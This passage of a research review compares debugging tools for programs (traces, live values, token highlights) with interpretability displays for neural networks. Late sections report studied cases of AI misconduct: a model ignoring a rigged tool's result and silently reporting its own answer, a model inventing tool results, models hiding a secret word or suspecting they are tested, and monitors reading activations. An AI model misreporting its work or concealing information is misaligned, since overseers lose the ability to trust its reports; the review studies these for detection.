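The ranking did not significantly speed up the students as a whole on either task. On Tetris, they averaged 12 minutes 42 seconds with it and 14 minutes 14 seconds without it. Among the ten students who solved both tasks, those with the ranking were clearly faster on Tetris (8:51 compared with 14:28) but not on NanoXML. The researchers chose this group after seeing the results, so the finding needs confirmation.

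The students' clicks showed one reason the benefit was small. Of the ten who clicked on the faulty line in the ranking, only one stopped using the tool then. The others kept using it for another ten minutes on average. Like the debugger users who dismissed the buggy code in ArgoUML, they had looked at the right place without recognising it. Most students also jumped around the list instead of working through it in order, looking for lines that fitted their own ideas about the cause.

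Like the ranking, the Whyline leads people to a location in the code, but it helped more. This may be partly because finding the right place in 150,000 lines is a large part of the work, at least for a simple problem like the checkbox. Whyline users also reached the code through a series of causes that began with something they knew was wrong, while students with the ranking got a list of apparently unrelated lines and no reason for any of them. No experiment has compared the two tools directly, so it is unclear how much each difference matters.

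Many of Parnin and Orso's students asked for an explanation of why a line was on the list. Several also wanted to see the values that variables had when the line ran, and looking these up was a common reason for going back to breakpoints. The tests used to calculate the ranking had already run the code, so a tool could have recorded the values then and displayed them beside each line.

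## Does seeing run-time values help people judge code written by AI?

*Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested a display that puts run-time values beside each line of code. Participants judged code written by an AI assistant by watching it run, not by looking inside the language model that wrote it.

### An editor with live values

Their editor, LEAP, is for the programming language Python. The user describes a function, and the assistant suggests five versions of it. When the user previews one, boxes beside the code show the variables' values at each line for a test input. The values update as soon as the user edits the code or previews another version, an approach known as live programming.

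The 17 participants were mostly students. The researchers randomly assigned eight to LEAP and nine to the same editor without the boxes. The second group could still run the code and add print statements to see any value they wanted. Because both groups had access to run-time values, the experiment tested only whether making them easier to see helps people judge code.

Everyone had ten minutes for each of two tasks, and each task came with a fixed set of five suggestions. One task was to find the most common pair of neighbouring letters in a string, choosing the alphabetically first pair if there was a tie. None of the suggestions for this task were correct. The other task was to calculate statistics from a table of small, medium and large dogs, filling in each missing value with the average for dogs of that size. Two of the suggestions for this task were correct.

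The researchers compared what people believed about their code with whether it worked. They classed people as over-relying on the AI if they submitted wrong code without noticing the error, and as under-relying if they ran out of time before they had finished judging the suggestions. This definition of under-reliance is looser than "rejecting right answers", because it includes people who were slow.

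All three cases of over-reliance occurred on the letter-pair task, and all three cases of under-reliance occurred on the dog task. All six were in the group without live values, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant (*p* = .206 for each task). With such small groups, it would have been significant only if at least five of the nine people without live values had failed a task and nobody with live values had.

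One person failed both tasks, so the six failures came from five people. Five of the nine people without live values failed at least once, compared with none of the eight who had them (Fisher's exact test, *p* = 0.03). This test combines two different kinds of failure, and the choice to combine them was made after the results were known. The difference is a good reason to repeat the experiment with more people, but it doesn't establish the researchers' conclusion that live values lead to more accurate judgements.

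### What people did without live values

One of the three people who over-relied on the assistant never ran the code. The other two each tested only one suggestion and did not notice that two letter pairs were equally common. One of them had trusted a comment in the code that ties would be resolved alphabetically, but the code did not do this.

In all three cases of under-reliance, the person tried to look at run-time values but found it too laborious. One ran several suggestions without adding print statements, and so saw output from only one of them. Another added a print statement to each suggestion, but had to keep changing the statements and lost track of which suggestions had looked promising. The third printed the results of small pieces of code from different suggestions, hoping to combine the pieces, but ran out of time.

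Five of the eight people with live values found the problem with ties by looking at intermediate values. Only one person in the other group found it that way, though four others found it by other means. Like an execution trace, live values cover only one run, so they could reveal the problem only because the test input happened to contain a tie.

In the dog task, people with live values also reported less mental demand, effort and frustration on a standard workload questionnaire, and felt they had performed better. The result for frustration is convincing, because everyone with live values reported less of it than anyone without them (*p* = .0004). The other three results are weak evidence, because their *p*-values were between .015 and .048 and the researchers made ten such comparisons across the two tasks.

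On the letter-pair task, the groups reported similar effort, but people who saw live values rated their own performance slightly lower. Some of them had found the error but run out of time to fix it, so they knew they had failed. People who submitted wrong code without noticing had no such reason to rate themselves lower. Like the Whyline, the display helped people more with finding faults than with fixing them.

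### Highlighting words the model was unsure about

A coding assistant can also display numbers from the model that wrote the code. Some tools highlight tokens that the model gave a low probability, on the theory that these are the most likely to be mistakes. The probabilities come from the last step of the model's computation, so they are much simpler than features or attribution graphs.

Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, tested these highlights with 30 programmers at a large US technology company. Each programmer tried to correct three short programs written by Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, with up to ten minutes per program. One program had no highlights, another had highlights on tokens with a probability below 0.694, and the third had highlights on tokens that a programmer was likely to edit. The researchers identified the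 likely edits by asking six other programmers to correct each program and marking the tokens that at least four of them changed. Both methods highlighted about the same amount of text.

| Average result | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Tokens likely to be edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time (minutes, limit 10) | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
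| Usefulness of highlights (of 7) | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Highlighting improbable tokens gave no significant benefit over no highlights on any measure. People worked about a minute faster with likely edits highlighted than with improbable tokens highlighted (*p* = .003). Compared with no highlights, highlighting likely edits led people to add significantly less code, but the gain in speed was not quite significant (*p* = .066). The differences in tests passed were not significant. The time limit probably hid part of the benefit of highlighting likely edits, since 70% of people ran out of time with no highlights or with improbable tokens highlighted, compared with 44% with likely edits highlighted.

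One program was supposed to convert numbers to base 7, but it added an extra 0 to every result. The likely-edit highlights marked only that 0, while the probability highlights marked correct words such as "if" and "return". Another program used the keyword "end", which is wrong in Python. The probability highlights did not mark it, presumably because Codex had written much of the program in the style of Ruby, where "end" is expected.

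The comparison gave the likely-edit highlights a strong advantage, because they came, in effect, from people who had already fixed the same programs. Vasconcelos and colleagues call this a best case. A real assistant would have to predict edits to code that nobody has corrected yet.

Even these highlights could mislead people. In the base-7 program, deleting the highlighted 0 made the program pass every test, but it still failed on one unusual input because some code was missing. Three of the nine people with likely-edit highlights submitted this incomplete fix. People in the other conditions made the same mistake about as often, so the highlights may not have caused it, but those with likely-edit highlights submitted the incomplete fix sooner. Highlights can't mark missing code, and several participants said they assumed unmarked code was correct.

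### The program and the model that wrote it

Live values show what a program does, whereas token probabilities show how likely the model was to write each word, which can be a poor guide to whether the code works. Suppose a model is naming a variable and gives "count" a probability of 0.40, "total" 0.35 and "n" 0.25. Any of the three would work, but a tool that highlights tokens below a threshold of 0.694 will highlight whichever one the model picks. The tool will not highlight a familiar but unsuitable command if the model gives it a high probability.

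Live values are also easier to judge than token probabilities. Someone who sees that two letter pairs both occur three times can compare this with the instructions and notice that the program needs to handle a tie. Most people don't know what probability a correct token should have. But the two experiments used different tasks and measures, and neither compared live values with probabilities directly.

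Researchers disagree about how well token probabilities predict errors. *Enhancing Automated Program Repair via Faulty Token Localization and Quality-Aware Patch Refinement* (2025) cites a study in which uncertain tokens were significantly more likely to be wrong. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) describes such signals as often poorly calibrated, meaning that the stated confidence doesn't match how often the code is right. In the experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, token probabilities barely predicted which tokens programmers would change. Programmers who saw no highlights changed about 23% of the improbable tokens, compared with 21% of all tokens.

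Activations may contain a better signal. Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, had language models repair faulty AI-written programs with as few changes as possible. They then trained probes on the activations of a small model reading the original code, to estimate the probability that each line would need editing. They scored these estimates with

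skill = (*B*₀ − *B*) / *B*₀,

where *B* is the average squared difference between the estimated probability and the outcome (1 if the line needed editing, 0 if not), and *B*₀ is the same error for someone who always gives the overall rate. If 10% of lines need editing, *B*₀ is 0.09. The probes' skill was about 0.2, which in this example would reduce the error to 0.072. That is useful information, but far from a reliable list of faulty lines.

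These probes worked because the researchers had trained them on which lines needed repair. They did not show the original model's computation, since the small model had not written the code. A display based on activations can therefore help people judge a program if it predicts the program's faults, although Gros and Devanbu did not test theirs on people.

Another approach is to keep the probabilities but filter them. *HiLDe* (Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that highlights a token only if one of the model's alternatives would significantly change what the program does. A second language model makes that judgement and explains the alternatives. For example, when the assistant suggests a way to scramble stored passwords, the user can see that another method would be more secure. In an experiment, 18 participants produced significantly fewer security flaws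 with this tool than with an ordinary assistant. The explanations contained security advice that the ordinary assistant didn't give, so the advice may have helped more than the highlights did.

### How people check AI's work now

The experiments on live values and highlights date from the early days of AI coding assistants. Codex wrote the programs in June 2022, and more than half of Vasconcelos and colleagues' participants had never used an AI coding tool. Leading models now solve problems this small with little trouble, and many programmers give whole tasks to coding agents, which edit files and run commands themselves. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which the share of developers using agents rose from 31% in 2025 to 59% in April 2026, though the later survey was smaller.

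Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. About half found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the amount of code agents produce. These difficulties make run-time checks more attractive, but a change that spans dozens of files produces far more run-time values than a ten-minute exercise. Ferdowsi and colleagues limited their study to small, self-contained tasks partly because live programming works poorly on complex programs.

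Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, watched 13 experienced developers work with agents. Twelve used agent-written code, and ten of those checked it by running it, through its interface or from the command line. Only two used a debugger or browser developer tools, which can show what happens inside a running program. Nine of the twelve reviewed every change to the code. The other three were working on unfamiliar tasks and relied more on watching the program's output.

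Scientists' checks are often less formal. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 506 accounts from 2025 in which researchers described using AI for one programming task. Of these, 53% mentioned running the code, 23% inspecting its output and 19% reading the code. Only 3% mentioned automated tests, and 2% a review by another person. These figures are minimums, because people may have left out some checks.

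Researchers who reported more checks were no more confident in their evaluation of the code. Their confidence correlated more strongly with how much they trusted the AI tool (0.33) and their own ability to do the task without it (0.30). Trust may therefore partly replace checking, although short written accounts are a crude measure of what people did.

People can easily catch some errors by looking at the results. A researcher who asks for thicker lines on a graph can see whether they are thicker. But if the code dropped some of the data before drawing the graph, the graph may look normal. O'Brien and colleagues note that earlier findings about such checks conflict. They cite research on GridBook, a spreadsheet that accepts formulas in plain language, where inspecting data by eye made people overconfident in wrong results. Spreadsheet users in *What It Wants Me To Say* (2023) found it easy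 to check a few results by eye, but thought this would be inadequate for a table with thousands of rows.

*How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (Gu, Shang and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with an invented example. An analyst asks how many different products bought in November were returned, and the AI answers five. He reads its explanation, skims the code and accepts the answer. But the AI had counted every returned unit, and only two different products had been returned. The intermediate table would have shown this, but five seemed plausible, so he had no reason to open it.

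Gu and colleagues watched 22 professional analysts check AI-written analyses. The analysts often began with what the AI had done and turned to the data once they noticed a problem. An analyst who works this way may never examine the data behind an error that looks reasonable. Live values might help because analysts can see them before they suspect a mistake.

Coding agents also take actions that leave no trace in the finished program, such as reading a file of passwords or deleting data, so running the program won't reveal them. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Only 20% of all respondents kept or audited a log of what their agents had done.

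## Which findings from programming tools carry over to neural networks?

Programmers found faults more often with the Whyline, which traces a program's output back to its causes, than with an ordinary debugger. Extravis, which displays a recorded run of a program, helped people work out which parts call which others. Whether displays of activations could help people as much depends on how closely a neural network resembles a program.

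In some respects, a neural network closely resembles an ordinary program. It runs on a computer, and researchers can record every number it computes. They can also rerun it on the same input with one of those numbers changed and see the effect on the output. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Chris Olah, 2022) compares studying a network to reverse-engineering compiled software, which means working out what a program does from its machine instructions alone. In this comparison, the network's weights correspond to the instructions, its activations to the contents of memory, and a neuron or feature to a variable.

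But people in the programming experiments had an easier task than reverse engineers, because they could read the names programmers had given to classes and functions even when they couldn't see the source code. Reverse engineers generally have no variable names, and must first work out which parts of memory belong together as one variable. As Olah points out, a line such as *y* = *x* + 5 means nothing to someone who doesn't know what *x* and *y* are. He expects networks to be at least as hard to understand as a large, complicated compiled program. A finding about Java programmers would therefore have to hold first for compiled code and then for networks, and the experiments described earlier tested neither.

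### Exact records and approximations

An execution trace contains the calls and values that occurred. Raw activations are just as exact, but people can't read them, and most readable displays replace them with an approximation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' natural-language autoencoders, for example, recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in a model's activations from their written descriptions.

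Researchers who build attribution graphs usually correct for this error on the prompt they are studying. They calculate the difference between a layer's real output and that of its readable stand-in, and add it back as a separate "error" term. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that the corrected stand-in behaves exactly like the original model, but only on that prompt.

The correction can fail once somebody changes a feature. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) describes a test in which researchers altered features, then used the true new values of later features to predict the effect on the output. Their predictions matched the real effect almost perfectly when they also updated the error term, but were off by an average of 0.269 logits when they kept the old one. Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, and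 an error of that size changes the odds between two candidate words by about 30%. The features therefore left out a part of the computation that responded to the change.

Some stand-ins are much more accurate. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), the stand-in for a 0.6-billion-parameter model agreed with the original on the most likely next token 98.7% of the time, on a limited set of prompts. But *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distinguishes between reproducing each layer's output and reproducing the whole model's behaviour, and shows that a stand-in can do well on one and worse on the other.

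The same paper concludes that many learned features are essentially individual neurons, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues for using neurons directly. Diagrams built from a network's neurons would not need a learned dictionary, so they would avoid its errors. But readers would again have to interpret neurons that respond to several unrelated things.

Most readable displays of activations are not yet as exact as a program trace. How much this matters to people has to be inferred, because these studies measured errors in the displays, not the judgements of people reading them.

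### Variables without reliable names

Programmers choose variable names to describe what the variables hold. Feature labels are guesses made afterwards, and the features themselves depend partly on chance.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 sparse autoencoders on activations from GPT-2, an old language model. The autoencoders had the same data and settings but different random starting points. For each feature in one dictionary, the researchers calculated

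stability = other dictionaries with a closely matching feature ÷ 95.

The average was about 0.75, so a newly trained dictionary would have no close match for about a quarter of the old features. Most features appeared in nearly every dictionary or in almost none.

The unstable features were less important, which makes the instability less of a problem. They were active on about 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and often responded to punctuation or fragments of words. Removing them barely affected the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled features from several dictionaries and kept the ones that recurred most. The resulting dictionary was more stable and described the activations about as well as an ordinary one, so newer methods can narrow this gap.

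Wrong labels are harder to fix in neural networks than in programs. In experiments by Tian and colleagues, some features that looked clear stayed inactive on passages that closely resembled their known examples. Features were on average less reliable in dictionaries of a million features than in dictionaries of 65,000. One known cause is that training encourages the autoencoder to use few features at a time, so a "math" feature may stay inactive when a more specific "algebra" feature is active. In an ordinary program, a variable called "total" keeps its value even when another variable holds a subtotal.

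Activation-to-text tools replace labels with sentences, which can contain many more wrong details. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined four natural-language autoencoders that Anthropic had released. A language model judged that the source text contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of the claims in their descriptions. In an example from one of the researchers' own tests, the source gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave three invented names. However, another language model used the released tools' descriptions to answer questions about the source's topic, sentiment or grammar with 79% to 86% accuracy.

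An unsupported claim may still be right about the model, which may have inferred something the text doesn't state. But training rewards a description for helping to rebuild the activation, whether or not its details are right. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can do this by identifying the activation without describing it correctly. Similarly, "the man in the blue coat" can help somebody find the right person in a crowd even if the coat is green.

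To test how much the details matter, Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, changed each of 1,517 specific claims in a released tool's descriptions to a false alternative and measured how much worse the rebuilt activation became. The original descriptions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but changing a claim made a detectable difference in only about 2% of cases. This is a lower bound because the test was not very sensitive. It detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If it missed specific claims equally often, the true share would still be only about 7%.

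Even a careful reader may be unable to pick out the false details. In a test from *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a language model acting as a monitor compared the true account of an activation with alternatives. It favoured the true account in all 320 comparisons with accounts of other activations, but in only 56% to 64% of comparisons with fluent versions that contained one, two or four false claims. Guessing would give 50%.

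Several groups are trying to make the descriptions more accurate. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, had a language model reward true claims and penalise false ones during a short final stage of training. The descriptions became substantially more accurate about the text, but they became vague when the researchers did this throughout training. Lek and colleagues instead changed the original reward so that it also credits a description for ruling out some of the possible activations. Their version was about as useful as the original, and its confabulation increased less during training.

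Dingeto trained the model under study so that a probe could easily read certain facts from its activations. This is rather like writing a program with clear variable names. On a small open model, an independent probe ranked a true claim above a false one 96% of the time after this training, compared with 82% without it. The method covers only facts that somebody has chosen in advance.

The evidence on labels and descriptions comes mostly from tests on models and AI judges. Experiments on people have covered image features, and they give little reason to expect people to notice wrong labels, because participants' confidence hardly changed when the features became harder to locate.

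### What was active and what caused the output

When a Whyline user asked where a colour came from, the tool showed the user the operation that had produced it. But most displays of activations show only what was active. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) note in *circuit-tracer*, their paper on free software for building attribution graphs, that some active features have no causal role in the model's behaviour.

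Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give an example from Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. The model assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after the opening "In Turkey, people commonly speak". The researchers ranked features by how strongly their activity was associated with the answer. Switching off the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability, but switching off the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, so that feature had been making the right answer less likely.

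They chose this example after seeing the results, but the overall pattern was similar. Across four pairs of models and autoencoders, they predicted whether switching off a feature would raise or lower the model's score for the answer. Predictions based on association got the direction right in only 17% to 35% of cases. This is worse than random guessing, probably because the predictions used only the last token and so implied no change for features active only at earlier tokens. Predictions based on the gradient, which measures how the output responds to tiny changes in the activations, were right in 91% to 97% of cases.

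Written descriptions of activations also give limited information about what caused a model's answer. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 31 multiple-choice questions, each with a black square next to one option. The square marked the right answer to the first 30 questions and a wrong answer to the last. If the model got the last question wrong, they removed the square and checked whether the model's answer changed. Another language model then read a description of the activations at the square and judged whether the square had influenced the answer.

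Its judgements stopped improving early in the autoencoder's training, and none of the researchers' changes to the method helped. One explanation they suggest is that activations contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. This would also fit CHIVE, in which the tools did not help AI agents predict the effect of editing a prompt.

Tests on AI agents suggest that this difference matters. In Pando, agents inferred a model's hidden decision rule better with relevance patching, which scores each fact's contribution to the decision, than with sparse-autoencoder features. Nobody has run the same comparison on people.

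### Intervening instead of following recorded causes

Interventions offer another way to look for causes. Mueller and colleagues define the effect of an activation *z* as

effect = *m*(*z* unchanged) − *m*(*z* set to another value),

where *m* is some measure of the output, such as the probability of a word. Suppose a model gives "Austin" a probability of 0.80, which drops to 0.30 when somebody switches off its "Texas" features. The effect of those features is 0.50.

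A person could use interventions to work backwards, much as a Whyline user asks one question after another. After finding that the "Texas" features affect "Austin", they could switch off earlier features to see which ones affect the "Texas" features. This might lead them to the "Dallas" features, and from there to the word in the prompt. In one way, interventions provide more than a debugger's record, because they show what would have happened if a value had been different.

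They also have several disadvantages. A value in a Java program usually depends directly on a handful of others, whereas in a network nearly every number depends on nearly every number in the previous layer. A complete list of dependencies would therefore be useless, and people need to know which ones are strong. Testing the effect of every feature takes a separate run for each. In the experiments on Gemma 2 2B in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), between 10,700 and 31,100 features differed between a prompt and an altered version of it. Gradients can estimate all these effects much faster, but Hanna and colleagues describe such estimates as lower in quality.

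Someone who intervenes on a neural network must choose a new value for the feature they change, which a debugger that follows recorded causes doesn't require. They can set the feature to zero to test what happens without it, or copy in a value from another prompt to test what happens when that value replaces the original. These two tests can give different results.

Interventions can miss a real cause if the network has more than one way to reach the answer. The graph for the Dallas prompt contained a direct path to "Austin" as well as one through "Texas". If either were enough on its own, switching off one would hardly change the output. A program's record shows which operation produced a value, even if another could have produced it.

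Changing only what one means to change can also be hard. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this with the couplet in which the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". In the description of the activation, they replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activation at the end of the first line.

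At a strong enough setting, this changed the rhyme about half the time, usually to "mouse" or "house". Some endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The changed rhymes are good evidence that the description captured something the model used. The failures are harder to interpret because the description might have been wrong, or the plan might have been spread over other tokens or stored more usefully in another layer.

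Better ways of choosing which features to change may help. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports the preliminary result that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether changing it will steer the model's behaviour.

Interventions are the closest available counterpart to a debugger's dependency tracking, but we can only infer that they would help people in the same way. TalkTuner let users adjust the chatbot's estimates of them, but the study did not test whether this helped them identify what caused the chatbot's answers.

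### Knowing what would be correct

A debugger doesn't show what a program should have done, and some Whyline users already had difficulty with this. With neural networks, people often have a standard for the output but none for the internal values, since nobody decided in advance how a "Texas" feature, for example, should behave.

In one of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' case studies, a user gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a calculation tool. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that instead of the tool's result, and an attribution graph supported this.

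Together, the two displays show fairly well how the model reached the answer, but they can't show whether the answer was a fault. The sum was right, which was enough for a user who only wanted the answer. But the model's instructions required it to report the tool's results accurately, and it failed by that standard.

Claims about what a model believes are even harder to check. The same researchers used descriptions of activations to detect when a model suspected that it was being tested. The descriptions indicated suspicion in only two of 50 ordinary coding conversations, and both were about designing tests. In those two, the descriptions apparently reflected the subject of the conversation, which may have been unrelated to what the model believed about its own situation.

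The researchers couldn't observe the model's beliefs, so they compared situations that should make it more or less suspicious. When they rewrote test scenarios to be more realistic, signs of suspicion became less common, as one would expect. This result supports the method in general, but it can't show whether a particular description is right.

Researchers can supply the missing standard by designing tasks with known answers. Bazzani and Mossing gave a model office tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases in which it invented a result without admitting it. Their interpretability tool's descriptions sometimes contained phrases such as "mock license records". But the results varied so much between training runs that the researchers did not use this test to compare versions of their tool. Outside such tests, people must still decide what counts as a fault.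 When they are unsure, they would probably gain less from a display, though this too is an inference.

### Learning to read the display

Programmers spend years learning to read code, and they regularly find out whether they understood it correctly by seeing whether a repair works. People who interpret features or descriptions of activations rarely get such clear feedback.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues look for recurring themes, and their data support this practice. General claims were true more often than specific ones, and true claims recurred more often than false ones. But they could check only claims about the text given to the model, and the same practice may not work for claims about the model's reasoning.

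A limited search found no experiment that taught people such rules and then tested their judgement of a model. Studies of other displays suggest that experience doesn't always help. People with more machine-learning experience read charts of a model's inputs more accurately, but people who knew about convolutional networks were no better at matching photographs to units. The Whyline worked well for novices, which suggests that good design can partly replace training.

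Feedback might work better than rules. People who saw fifty of a network's answers to questions about photographs became much better at predicting the next fifty. People who read activations could practise in a similar way on models whose faults are already known. It is still unclear whether they would then do better on unknown faults.

### What does carry over

Four findings about programs don't depend on exact records or well-chosen names, so they have a better chance of holding for networks.

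| Finding about programs | Does it hold for networks? | Evidence for networks |
|---|---|---|
| A trace shows only the run that was recorded | Yes | Inferred from how the displays work |
| Large displays need filtering | Probably | Inferred, with some support from interviews with people |
| The benefit depends on the task | Yes | Tested on AI agents |
| Answering a question helps more than showing everything | Unclear | Tested on AI agents, with mixed results |

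A display of activations is more like a trace than source code, because it covers only one input. A graph for the Dallas prompt, for example, doesn't show how the model would handle a question about Oakland. Olah argues that code is valuable because it compactly describes a program's behaviour for a vast number of possible inputs, and he hopes that a network's weights could eventually do the same.

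Even within one run, a reader can look in the wrong place. Bazzani and Mossing tested models that other researchers had trained to keep a word secret. Descriptions of the models' activations mentioned the word far more often at the start of the reply than anywhere else.

Filtering is unavoidable, but the best filter depends on what people are looking for. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* limited each graph to the 7,500 most influential features, which is still far too many to read. Bazzani and Mossing tried to shorten the material by averaging activations over a stretch of text before describing them. As the stretch got longer, the descriptions revealed a secret word less often, but invented results became easier to detect until the stretch was longer than the passage that contained them. The only direct evidence from people is that students found even a much-reduced attribution graph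 overwhelming.

The benefit also depends on what the reader can already work out. Bazzani and Mossing had Qwen3-8B judge a blogger's age group, an essay writer's native language and the period of a book. Qwen3-8B was nearly always more accurate with descriptions of its own activations than with the text itself. Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model, did far better than Qwen3-8B with the text alone, so the descriptions had less to add. People who find a text or piece of code difficult might also gain more from a display than experts would.

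It is hardest to tell whether letting people ask questions carries over. Activation oracles answer questions about a model's activations, but they only partly resemble the Whyline, which took its answers from recorded causes. An oracle is a language model and can be wrong. Oracles helped AI agents find some hidden behaviours in AuditBench but gave no benefit in CHIVE.

Relevance patching is closer to the Whyline because it works backwards from the output, although it doesn't answer questions in words. Its results in Pando suggest that tracing causes back from the output may matter more than the question-and-answer format. That would be a reason to build displays for people that do the same, but so far only AI agents have tested the idea on networks.
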